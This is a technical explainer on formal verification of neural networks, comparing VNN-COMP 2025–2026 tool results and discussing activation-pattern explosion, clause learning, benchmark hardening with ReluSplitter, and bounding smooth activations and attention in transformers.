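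α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes. A cut is an extra linear inequality that every real run of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate, like $p - q \le z$ in the example with two ReLUs. One of its methods for finding cuts, BICCOS, gets them from subproblems that the tool has already proved. If no counterexample exists with neurons 3 and 8 on and neuron 12 off, the 0/1 variables of any remaining counterexample must satisfy

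$$a_3 + a_8 - a_{12} \le 1.$$

The inequality excludes this one combination of the three neurons' phases, whatever phases the other neurons have. It can also tighten the bounds in subproblems where the three phases are not yet fixed.

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, records the same information as a logical clause: neuron 3 is off, or neuron 8 is off, or neuron 12 is on. The technique, conflict-driven clause learning, comes from solvers for logical formulas. If the network has 30 unstable neurons, this clause rules out $2^{27}$ (about 134 million) of the $2^{30}$ combinations. In any later subproblem where neurons 3 and 8 are on, the solver can also infer that neuron 12 is on without splitting on it.

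Exhaustive symbolic execution can prune only the activation patterns that no input produces. A learned clause can also rule out feasible patterns, because the tool has already established that none of them violates the property. The clause must be short to save work, because one that lists every split leading to the current subproblem rules out only the patterns that branch and bound has just dealt with.

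### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, compares tools on the same sets of problems, called benchmarks. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each incorrect result. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The regular track had 24 benchmarks in 2026, so the maximum score was 2,400. The 2025 figures below are out of 1,600 and come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

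| Tool | Main method | Score 2026 | Score 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound, cuts | 2,344.0 | 1,566.9 |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, MILP, branch and bound | 2,278.6 | – |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 1,228.4 |
| NeuralSAT | Relaxation with clause learning | 1,725.5 | 1,430.2 |
| NNV | Star sets, first approximate and then exact | 1,149.5 | 796.4 |
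| CORA | Zonotopes, splits on inputs and neurons | 1,055.5 | 987.2 |
| Bright | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,000.5 | – |
| n2v | Star sets and zonotopes | 984.5 | – |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds without splits | 665.3 | – |
| ACT | Relaxation, branch and bound | 650.3 | – |
| nnenum | Star sets, several levels of approximation | 489.3 | 740.3 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 450.8 | 593.3 |
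| Agate | Intervals, splits on inputs | 0 | – |

In both years the organisers concluded that the best tools combine linear bounds, branch and bound, and a GPU. In 2026, SuperSimple, which its developer entered as a baseline, proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Both tools use the same library for linear bounds, but SuperSimple never splits, so the difference gives an idea of how much splitting contributes.

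This comparison overstates the value of splitting in everyday use, because several benchmarks leave out the properties that simple linear bounds can prove. On one of these, the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, SuperSimple proved no properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. On a malware classification benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 and α,β-CROWN proved 121. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and took part in only 17 benchmarks.

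The tool nnenum, which grew out of the path enumeration of Bak and colleagues, came eleventh in the table, but this does not show that merging beats enumeration by a wide margin. nnenum tries approximations first and splits when they fail, so it also merges and then undoes the merge. Its score was also low because it took part in only 13 of the 24 benchmarks, and so missed up to 1,100 points, and because it received 58 penalties. Of these, 54 were on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, where it solved 78 per cent of the problems but the penalties reduced its score to 2.9. Without any penalties its total would have been about 617, which would still have left it in eleventh place.

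The tools also ran on different hardware. The competition offers machines of equal cost, and nnenum's developers chose one with 64 processor cores and no GPU, while all the tools in the top eight ran on a machine with a GPU. The lack of a GPU need not be decisive, as PyRAT came third in 2025 without one. The amount of engineering varies as well. Vibecheck comes from the same group at Stony Brook University as nnenum, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It still includes star sets, but it adds linear bounds, a MILP solver and branch and bound on a GPU, and it scored more than four times as high as nnenum. This result strongly supports combining methods, but it reveals little about how much any single method contributes.

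The ACAS Xu benchmark allows a fairer comparison. It has 186 problems, each with a limit of 116 seconds:

| ACAS Xu, 2026 | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT | 139 | 47 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 |

On these networks, nnenum proved as many properties as the winner. On one of them it was faster, taking 0.99 seconds against 2.37, but on another it took 61.5 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 2.26. A tool built around star sets can therefore be competitive on small networks with few inputs, although its running time varies much more between properties. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties for VGGNet-16, a much larger image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, so they are easier than the network's size suggests.

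The ranking also depends on rules unrelated to merging. In 2025, accepting counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth would have swapped NNV and nnenum. NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth in 2026, with 94 penalties, although the two reports list the same version of its code. It would have come third if the penalized answers had earned zero points instead. The 2026 rules were stricter about counterexamples, which may account for some of the drop.

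False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample to the same property. For example, ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of two small vision transformers, while the next best tool proved 123. This set excludes most properties with known counterexamples, so it was unlikely to expose a false proof. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

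Even the winning method, α,β-CROWN, leaves many properties undecided within practical time limits. For a new benchmark in 2026, Kaulen ran it on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds for each property. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them. For one network, it ran out of time on 14 per cent of the properties, although Kaulen had used a training method designed to produce networks that tools can prove robust.

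## Where activation-pattern explosion differs from path explosion in programs

Program paths and activation patterns both multiply with the number of branches. In a program this happens mainly because loops repeat and inputs can have any length, while in a ReLU network it happens because every neuron branches on every input. A single path is therefore easier to analyse in a network than in a program, but the set of paths is harder to divide into parts that a tool can handle separately.

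### Analysing one path

*Neuro-Symbolic Execution* (Shen, Ramesh and colleagues, 2018) uses a simplified web server function to illustrate the difficulties with programs. The function reads a request that contains an address and a version, and copies both into a buffer with room for 100 characters. One loop reads characters until it finds a space, and another reads until it finds a line break. The buffer overflows if the lengths of the address and version add up to more than 98, so KLEE has to try different positions for the space and the line break until they do. Each combination of lengths is a separate path, and the code sets no limit on either length.

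A feedforward network has no loops, so one with $N$ ReLUs has at most $2^N$ activation patterns, a bound known before the analysis starts.

All paths through a network also have the same length, because every run performs the same multiplications in the same order and evaluates all N tests. This makes the time per path predictable and suits graphics processors. In the web server function, by contrast, a request that starts with "POST" fails the first test and ends the run, while a valid request passes through at least one test per character.

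Shen and colleagues list several kinds of constraint that solvers handle badly, including string operations and non-linear arithmetic on real numbers. Calls to the operating system are also difficult, so tools often replace them with hand-written models, which can leave out cases such as a failed call. A trained ReLU network has no such constraints or system calls, and an LP solver can check any of its path conditions in polynomial time.

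Rounding is an exception, because it depends on the software and hardware that run the network. An input close to the limit of a property may violate it on one system and satisfy it on another. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues therefore checked all counterexamples with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that missed the output condition by up to 0.0001 still earned full points, but it did not count against tools that had proved the property.

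Neighbouring paths are also more alike in a network, whose output cannot jump at a branch as a program's can. Neighbouring patterns normally differ in the phase of one neuron. If $w$ is the total weight with which that neuron's output reaches the network's output, the affine functions on the two sides differ by

$$f_{\text{on}}(x) - f_{\text{off}}(x) = w\,z(x).$$

The difference between the output formulas of two patterns that differ in one ReLU is zero on the boundary, where $z = 0$, and grows linearly with distance from it. For the patterns 1111 and 1101 of the four-ReLU network, it is $(\tfrac32 - x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2 - \tfrac12) = -2z_3$. This continuity lets an attack follow the slope of the output from one region into the next, and it limits the error from covering both phases of a ReLU with one triangle.

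### Why the branches are hard to separate

A program with 300 if-statements can have only 301 paths. Suppose it checks 300 fields of a form in order and stops at the first invalid one. It has one path for each field that can be the first to fail and one for a form without errors. A network with 300 ReLUs evaluates all 300 tests on every input, whatever their results, so it can have billions of patterns even with only five input variables.

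The conditions also depend on more of the input. Each loop test in the web server function reads one character, but a neuron in a fully connected network usually depends on every input. With 784 inputs and 1,000 ReLUs, the path condition for a single pattern can contain 784,000 coefficients.

### Remedies that depend on separation

Symbolic execution tools save work by treating unrelated parts of a program separately and reusing earlier results. Four common remedies for path explosion are much less useful in a network with dense layers, where every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer.

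Constraint slicing divides the path condition into groups that share no variables. Suppose the path condition is `a > 0`, `a < 5` and `b < 10`, and the next test is `b > 3`. KLEE passes only the constraints on `b` to its solver, since `a` cannot affect the answer. In a dense layer, every inequality contains every input, so there is only one group. Convolutional layers read small patches of an image, but the patches overlap, so shared inputs connect the constraints to one another.

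Slicing would work on the sum of 20 functions from the previous section because each function has its own input. A tool could bound each function separately by checking its two patterns, which takes 40 checks in total instead of 1,048,576 for the whole sum. Trained networks rarely divide into parts with separate inputs.

Function summaries describe a function as a list of cases, each with a condition and a result. If a program calls an absolute-value function in a hundred places, the tool analyses it once and reuses the two cases. A feedforward network uses each dense layer only once per run, so there are no repeated calls. A summary of an ACAS Xu layer with 50 inputs and 50 ReLUs could also need up to $2^{50}$ cases to cover arbitrary inputs. The patterns that Gopinath and colleagues used to divide an ACAS Xu proof in two are a partial exception. They summarise the first few layers in a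 single statement, which is enough to prove one property but does not describe everything those layers do.

Solver caching reuses earlier answers. If a set of constraints has no solution, any set that contains it has none either, so the tool can reject the larger set without calling the solver. In a network, the first layer's inequalities are the same on every path, but later ones change with the phases of earlier ReLUs. In the four-ReLU network, a stored answer about `z4 > 0` from a path where $h_3$ is off can't be reused on a path where $h_3$ is on.

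Giving every pre-activation and every ReLU output its own variable, as in *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), recovers some of the benefit. The layer equations are then the same for all patterns, and changing a neuron's phase alters only the constraints on that neuron. An LP solver can start from the solution for a neighbouring pattern, though it still has to solve the new problem.

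Tools can also store combinations of phases instead of inequalities. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) presents an addition to Marabou that records combinations it has ruled out and reuses them in related queries about the same network. For example, if no counterexample within a distance of 0.05 from an image has a certain combination, none within 0.03 has it either. In tests on three tasks, including finding the largest distance at which a network is robust, this made verification up to 1.9 times faster, which is useful but small compared with the exponential growth in activation patterns.

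The fourth remedy is to skip code that cannot affect the property. If the property concerns only a program's return value, the tool can ignore code that only writes log messages, including its branches. In a dense network, nearly every neuron influences every output, so a tool can rarely remove any neurons at the start except those that are always off.

More neurons may become fixed on or off during the search. In the four-ReLU network, for example, $h_3$ and $h_4$ must be off once $h_1$ and $h_2$ are. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes VeriStable, a tool that looks for these newly stable neurons so that fewer combinations are left to examine.

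*Efficient Verification of ReLU-based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros et al., 2020) looks for pairs of neurons in which the phase of one determines the phase of the other. For example, if one ReLU has the pre-activation $x_1 - x_2$ and another has $x_2 - x_1 - 1$, the second must be off whenever the first is on. Such relations let a verifier rule out combinations of phases without checking each one separately. They arise because neurons share inputs, so this method can benefit from the same overlap that makes slicing useless.

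### Branches without a stated purpose

Two tests in the web server function lead to calls to `fatal`, with the messages "Unsupported request!" and "Unsupported protocol version". A tester can see that these paths handle errors, and can skip them when looking for the buffer overflow or concentrate on them when checking the error handling.

A network's weights give no such information. The neuron $h_3$ tests whether $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1, but nothing in the network indicates the purpose of that test. An engineer cannot recognise an error-handling path, and cannot write a rule such as "this branch must never run for a valid request" without first working out what the branch does. The partial patterns described earlier can link a group of neurons to a label, but only after data or a proof has established the link.

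Verifiers therefore have only numerical criteria for choosing which neuron to split on, such as the current bounds that *Learning to Split* (2025) mentions.

### Making the explosion smaller

Many different sets of weights can perform the same task about equally well, so engineers can look for a network that is easier to analyse. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2019) does this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards stable neurons. Plate and colleagues report that a standard penalty on the absolute size of the weights can also increase stability and tighten the bounds on pre-activations.

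Plate and colleagues also developed region reduction, a method for already trained networks. It finds neurons that are in the same phase on at least 90 per cent of sampled inputs and shifts their biases to keep them in that phase on all the samples, provided the shift is small enough. It also merges neurons whose outputs are nearly proportional. Each change introduces an error, which the method partly corrects by adjusting the biases of the next layer.

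They tested it on networks with five layers of 25 ReLUs, trained to approximate a function of two inputs with several peaks and valleys. They then used a MILP solver to find each network's lowest output. This is an optimisation problem, not a safety proof, but it uses the same 0/1 variables for the phases. The table shows averages over five networks. To prune a network, they removed a fifth of its neurons, chosen for their small weights, and then trained it further.

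| Network | Feasible patterns | Solver time (s) | Solver time with tighter bounds (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,717 | 146.5 | 49.3 |
| Region-reduced | 5,670 | 49.3 | 20.3 |
| Pruned | 5,154 | 31.7 | 10.0 |
| Trained with weight penalty | 8,560 | 10.2 | 3.3 |
| Weight penalty, region-reduced | 7,045 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| Weight penalty, pruned | 4,232 | 24.9 | 8.2 |

Region reduction removed 16 per cent of the patterns and cut solver time by two thirds. However, tighter bounds saved just as much time on the original networks without removing any patterns. The networks trained with a weight penalty had 27 per cent more patterns than the originals, but the solver was 14 times faster on them. Pruning halved their number of patterns but more than doubled the solver time. Plate and colleagues argue that the number of regions strongly affects solver time, but these results suggest that bound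 quality matters more.

The speedup was larger for networks with eight layers of 30 ReLUs that model biomass gasification, a chemical process. The solver could not finish any of the five original networks within two hours. It finished all five region-reduced networks in an average of 154 seconds, including the time for the reduction, although the average prediction error doubled from 0.0011 to 0.0022. For networks trained with the weight penalty, the solver needed only 19 seconds, and the error was 0.0012.

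### Making the explosion larger

Adding unstable neurons to a network is also possible without changing the function it computes. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, present ReluSplitter, a tool that does this to make test problems harder while keeping each problem's correct answer the same.

Their worked example has two inputs, with $x_1$ between 1 and 4 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. One neuron has the pre-activation $x_1 + x_2 + 1$. This is always between 3 and 7, so the neuron is stable. ReluSplitter picks a value inside that range, here 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three:

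$$n_a = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 3.5), \qquad n_b = \max(0,\; -x_1 - x_2 + 3.5),$$

$$n_m = \max(0,\; n_a - n_b + 4.5).$$

The difference $n_a - n_b$ is always $x_1 + x_2 - 3.5$, so $n_m$ has the same output as the original neuron. But $n_a$ and $n_b$ are both unstable, so the example now has four unstable neurons instead of two.

Li and Nguyen describe this as an increase from $2^2$ to $2^4$ possible branches, but the number of feasible patterns grows less. Away from the boundary, exactly one of $n_a$ and $n_b$ is on, so the new pair has two possible combinations instead of four, and at most 8 of the 16 patterns are feasible.

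The new neurons also loosen the bounds. They form the same kind of pair as $\max(0, z)$ and $\max(0, -z)$ in the previous section, so bounding each neuron with its own triangle allows an error of up to 0.94 in either direction in $n_a - n_b$, which the original neuron did not cause.

Li and Nguyen selected problems that the tools could solve quickly. For each problem, they made a ReluSplitter version and a control version with the same added neurons but no added instability. The table shows how much longer the ReluSplitter version took than the control, as a multiple of the original problem's running time.

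| Networks | α,β-CROWN, mean | α,β-CROWN, median | NeuralSAT, mean | NeuralSAT, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 11.54 | 0.02 | 5.28 | 0.25 |
| Oval21, convolutional | 1.86 | 0.79 | 8.72 | 1.49 |
| SRI ResNet | 3.17 | 0.00 | 3.87 | 0.68 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few problems became very slow while most hardly changed. On the MNIST networks, the largest increase for α,β-CROWN was 149 times the original running time. Li and Nguyen explain that fixed overhead, such as loading software, takes up most of the running time on the easiest problems and hides the effect. The effect could be severe on harder problems. When they reran 55 timed-out problems from the last two groups with a 20-minute limit, only seven were solved.

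The 2026 competition included a ReluSplitter benchmark with 120 problems. The best tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all of them despite the added instability. Because the benchmark mixed original and rewritten networks, the overall result does not show how much the rewriting slowed the tools down.

### Logical puzzles as networks

Another benchmark in the competition, sat_relu, consists of logic puzzles called 3-SAT problems. Each puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true.

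One ReLU can represent a clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, $\max(0,\, b - a - c)$ is 1 when "A or not B or C" is false and 0 when it is true. A network that subtracts the values for all clauses from 1 outputs 1 only if every clause is true.

The inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, though, and setting all of them to 1/2 would make every clause appear true. The network therefore needs a second output to detect such values. It can add up

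$$\max(0, x) - \max(0,\, 2x - 1)$$

for all the inputs. This expression is zero when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the second output is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. With $v$ variables and $c$ clauses, this construction uses $c + 2v$ ReLUs in one layer, the same number as the benchmark's networks. The second ReLU for each input switches at 1/2, so 100 variables give at least $2^{100}$ feasible patterns.

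The benchmark has 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, with between 2 and 100 variables and about 100 seconds for each puzzle. The table gives the 2026 results on both benchmarks:

| Tool | ReluSplitter: proofs (of 96) | ReluSplitter: counterexamples (of 24) | Puzzles: proved unsolvable (of 50) | Puzzles: solution found (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck | 96 | 24 | 50 | 50 |
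| NeuralSAT | 84 | 24 | 50 | 50 |
| Bright | 58 | 24 | 50 | 50 |
| CORA | – | – | 50 | 49 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 24 | 39 | 50 |
| ACT | 90 | 18 | 1 | 50 |
| NNV | 51 | 6 | 0 | 50 |
| n2v | 9 | 24 | 0 | 50 |
| SuperSimple | 28 | 24 | 31 | 34 |
| nnenum | – | – | 3 | 28 |

Finding a solution was much easier than proving that none exists. NNV and n2v found a solution to every puzzle that had one but never proved that a puzzle had none. SuperSimple's 31 proofs are doubtful because it also received 14 penalties on this benchmark.

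Four tools solved all 100 puzzles, even though the largest networks have far too many activation patterns to list. This is good evidence that a huge number of patterns does not by itself make a problem hard. It does not show that the tools can handle the worst cases, because programs designed for logical formulas solve random puzzles with 100 variables in a fraction of a second.

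## Smooth activations, softmax and attention

A network with smooth activations has only one path, because none of its operations branches. This avoids path explosion, but the solver must handle a single formula with exponentials and products nested many layers deep. According to Schlüter and Nolte, such repeated nonlinear functions make symbolic execution impossible in the general case. Verifiers can still prove properties of these networks using approximations and case splits added by the verifier.

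### Curves without straight pieces

Four smooth activation functions are common:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \tanh(z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z).$$

Here σ is the sigmoid, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. SiLU and GELU look like a ReLU with a rounded corner. SiLU differs from the ReLU by at most 0.28, and GELU by at most 0.17.

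None of the four is exactly straight on any interval. They are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point, and an analytic function that is straight on one interval is straight everywhere. Combining analytic functions gives another analytic function, so a network made only of affine maps and these activations has no linear regions unless it computes an affine function everywhere.

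Most large language models use such activations. The original transformer of 2017 used ReLU, while BERT and GPT-2 used GELU. Open-weight models such as Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 use SwiGLU, which computes two weighted sums, a and b, and returns SiLU(a) · b. Companies with closed models generally do not publish which activation they use. Replacing the SiLU in SwiGLU with a ReLU would not make the unit piecewise linear, because it would then return max(0, a) · b, which is quadratic in the input whenever a is positive.

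### Attention with two tokens

A transformer works on a list of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Its attention layers pass information between tokens. In the notation of Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, an attention layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

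Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are linear functions of the token and form the rows of Q, K and V. The dot products of a token's query with every token's key give a list of scores. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The output for the token is the average of the values under these weights.

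Suppose there are two tokens, each a single number. One is the variable x and the other is always 1. Let every query, key and value equal its token, so that $d_k = 1$. At token 1, the query is 1 and the scores are x and 1. The weight on token x is then

$$\frac{e^{x}}{e^{x}+e^{1}} = \sigma(x-1),$$

and the output is

$$x\,\sigma(x-1) + 1\cdot\big(1-\sigma(x-1)\big) = 1 + \mathrm{SiLU}(x-1).$$

The softmax in this layer produces a SiLU, even though the layer has no activation function. At token x, the query is x, so the scores are $x^2$ and x, and the output is $1 + (x-1)\,\sigma(x^2 - x)$.

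| x | Output at token 1 | Output at token x |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.762 | −0.762 |
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.731 | 1.881 |
| 3 | 2.762 | 2.995 |

The output at token 1 is 1 at x = 1, but it would be 1.231 there if it were affine between x = 0 and x = 2. A shorter interval would reduce the discrepancy but never remove it.

ReLUs in the other layers do not restore linear regions. Suppose the next layer applies max(0, y − 1.5) to the output y at token 1. This ReLU switches on at about x = 1.74, where SiLU(x − 1) = 0.5, and above that point its output is a curved function of x. With more inputs, the boundary between its on and off phases is generally curved too. A transformer with ReLUs still has activation patterns, but neither the path condition nor the result is linear, so an LP solver cannot check them exactly.

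### Bounds for curves, products and softmax

Verifiers enclose each smooth function between straight lines, much as they do with the ReLU. Between −1 and 1, SiLU curves upwards, so the line 0.231 + 0.5z through its two end points lies above it, and the tangent 0.5z lies below it. A tool can then work backwards through the network by substitution, as before. For every new operation, someone has to derive suitable lines and prove that they bound it, largely by hand. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) proposes using language models for this work.

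A product of a query entry q and a key entry k needs planes instead of lines. If q is at least $q_L$ and k is at most $k_U$, then $(q - q_L)(k_U - k)$ cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

$$qk \;\le\; k_U\,q + q_L\,k - q_L k_U.$$

The other two limits give a different upper plane. When q and k both range from −1 to 1, the planes are 1 + q − k and 1 − q + k. Each plane reaches 3 in one corner, although the product never exceeds 1. The average of the two planes is 1 everywhere.

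An earlier method, which Liu and colleagues treat as the state of the art, always uses the first of these planes. Their own tool, BuFFeT, combines both. The smaller of two planes $U_1$ and $U_2$ is $U_1 - \max(0, U_1 - U_2)$, which contains a ReLU. Replacing that ReLU by a line of slope λ through the origin gives the valid bound

$$U_1 - \lambda\,(U_1 - U_2), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

In the example, λ = 1/2 gives the average. BuFFeT thus adds a ReLU that the network does not have, so that it can reuse the methods developed for choosing the slopes of real ones. One version of the tool chooses slopes by a simple rule, and the other searches for good ones with an optimiser. Liu and colleagues compared both versions with the earlier method on ten sentiment classifiers, with 140 tasks for each. BuFFeT's bounds were tighter on most tasks but took longer to compute. *Parameterized Abstract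 Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also interpolates between existing bounds. Its method verified many cases that earlier methods could not, and in tests of the bounds themselves its advantage grew with network depth.

Robustness in these sentiment tests means that the vectors for selected words can each move by up to ε without changing the label. This covers a synonym only if its vector lies within ε of the original word's vector, and it does not cover adding or removing a word.

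Softmax is difficult to bound because its weights depend on one another. Suppose two scores each range from −1 to 1 and both tokens have the value 1. The output is always 1, since the weights add to 1. But each weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88, so a tool that bounds the weights separately allows outputs from 0.24 to 1.76. Bounding two ReLUs with separate triangles loses information in the same way.

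Winninger, Urban and Wei explain in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (2025) that zonotopes also describe softmax imprecisely. Hybrid constrained zonotopes add linear constraints and binary variables, so they can represent non-convex sets. Existing tools need a MILP solver to compute bounds from them, which takes exponential time in the worst case. Winninger and colleagues replace the solver with an optimisation method to avoid this exponential running time.

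The number of products is also a problem. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs of tokens, so if each query has 128 entries, a single attention head computes 128 million products between queries and keys. Standard implementations of linear bounds keep the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on one GPU, so its memory limits the size of the networks they can handle. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from large-model training to spread this data over several GPUs.

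### Splitting a curve

When the bounds are too loose, a tool can split the input range of a smooth function and bound each part separately. GenBaB (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies this form of branch and bound to smooth activations and products, and is now part of α,β-CROWN.

In an earlier example, separate triangles allowed max(0, z) − max(0, −z) − z, which is always zero, to reach 1/2 for z between −1 and 1. The same identity holds for SiLU:

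$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) - \mathrm{SiLU}(-z) - z = 0.$$

The table shows the upper bound on each function after dividing the range into equal parts. For SiLU, the bounds use the line through each part's endpoints and the tangent at its midpoint.

| Parts | Upper bound with ReLU | Upper bound with SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.004 |

One split at zero makes the ReLU bound exact, because ReLU is a straight line on each side. For SiLU, halving the width of each part only divides the error by about four. Eight parts are enough to prove that the function stays below 0.01, but no number of parts can prove that it is at most zero. To prove that, the tool would need an equation linking the two SiLUs, as p − q = z linked the two ReLUs.

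Each tool chooses where to cut a smooth function, since the network doesn't determine it. GenBaB computes good cut points in advance for each type of function and range, and looks them up during the search. Another tool could cut elsewhere and reach the same valid conclusion. The resulting cases therefore describe the proof more than the network, whereas ReLU phases describe something the network does on each input. The number of cases also has no limit like the $2^U$ for U unstable ReLUs, since a tool can always split a part again. Enough splits will in principle prove a property that holds with some margin, but the search may never end if there is no margin.

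Alternatively, one can replace each curve by straight segments, prove a limit on the error, and use an exact method on the result. With equal segments, keeping the error for SiLU below 0.001 between −8 and 8 takes up to 127 segments. Ten such neurons could then have about $10^{21}$ combinations, compared with 1,024 for ten ReLUs. Placing more segments where the curve bends most reduces the number. Products can be approximated in the same way, because

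$$qk = \tfrac14\big((q+k)^2 - (q-k)^2\big),$$

and each square depends on a single number. The proof must also account for how later layers magnify the errors. This is why a proof about a network with the hard tanh or hard sigmoid units that Antal and colleagues analyse does not carry over automatically to a network with the smooth versions.

### Results on vision transformers

The 2026 verification competition included two vision transformers that classify small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. One has two layers and cuts each image into four patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Each has three attention heads. The designers replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a number that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is an affine map after training.

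There were 200 properties, with 100 seconds for each. Every property allows each colour value to change by one shade out of 255. Ladner and colleagues also report results on a benchmark of 69 properties for networks that manage power grids. These networks use ReLUs to predict settings, then use sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines to check the settings against physical limits.

| Tool | Vision transformers: proofs | Power grids: proofs | Power grids: counterexamples |
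|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 62 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 60 | 6 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 34 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 45 | 3 |
| n2v | 20 | 13 | 3 |
| SuperSimple | – | 17 | 0 |
| NNV | – | 16 | 3 |

The table leaves out ACT because its proofs on the vision transformers, which took about a second each, are doubtful.

The designers removed properties that simple linear bounds could easily prove, so α,β-CROWN's success rate of 61.5 per cent is lower than it would be on ordinary images. However, the α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, and its transformers are much simpler than those in practical use and classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly. When α,β-CROWN succeeded, it often took less than three seconds, so the difficulty varies greatly from image to image.

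On the power grid networks, α,β-CROWN proved 62 properties and SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 17. This suggests that splitting helps a great deal on networks with smooth functions, though part of the difference may come from splitting the ReLUs or from using a GPU.

Having few inputs helps here too. In another benchmark, networks generate an image of a car and then estimate its distance. Some contain vision transformers, and the largest has 68 million parameters, but all have only five inputs. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 properties.

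In some benchmarks the transformer is not part of the proof. For safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the tools verify only a small classifier, with one layer of 128 ReLUs, that takes this list as input. A proof therefore guarantees the label for every list in a box, but it does not guarantee that the language model will map every rewording of a sentence into that box.

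The largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, more than five million times as many as the vision transformers in the benchmark. Liu and colleagues write that transformer verification is still at a very early stage, and these results support that view.

### Branches that remain in transformers

Some transformers contain discrete choices. With hard attention, a token takes its value only from the token with the highest score. In the two-token example, the scores for token 1 are x and 1, so its output is max(x, 1), which equals 1 + ReLU(x − 1). Softmax gave the same formula with SiLU in place of ReLU.

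At token x, hard attention compares the scores $x^2$ for token x and $x$ for token 1. It selects token x and outputs x if $x^2 > x$, which is true below 0 and above 1. In between, it selects token 1 and outputs 1, so the output jumps from 0 to 1 as x increases past zero. Hard attention therefore gives the network real branches, but their conditions can be quadratic and the output can be discontinuous.

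Sparsemax is a compromise between the two kinds of attention. It is a piecewise-linear replacement for softmax that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. At token 1, the weight on token x is 0 when x is below 0, x/2 when x is between 0 and 2, and 1 above that. The output in the middle case is

$$x\cdot\frac{x}{2} + 1 - \frac{x}{2},$$

which is still a curve, because the layer multiplies the weight by the value. Liao, Cheng and colleagues verified sparsemax transformers in 2023 with a solver that handles quadratic constraints as well as whole-number variables.

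Mixture-of-experts models branch more like ordinary programs. Many of their layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token. Only the highest-scoring experts run. Mixtral, an open-weight model from 2023, has 32 such layers and selects two of eight experts in each. That gives 28 possible pairs per layer and up to $28^{32}$, or about $10^{46}$, combinations for a single token.

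This resembles an if-statement more than a ReLU does, because the computer skips the code of the experts the router doesn't select. The output can also jump. Suppose two experts are nearly tied for second place, one would return 1 and the other 5, and whichever comes second gets a weight of 0.4. A tiny change in the input that swaps them changes the output by 1.6. As with the ReLU, running the model once shows the whole route, so a concolic tester could record it and look for inputs that take a different one. But finding such an input means solving for the router's scores, which depend on all the attention layers before the router.

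Verification tools do not always support this kind of choice. In one database application, a first network predicts which of several second-stage networks should handle a request. A competition benchmark based on this application replaces both stages with one larger network, because the tools could not conveniently handle the switch between networks.

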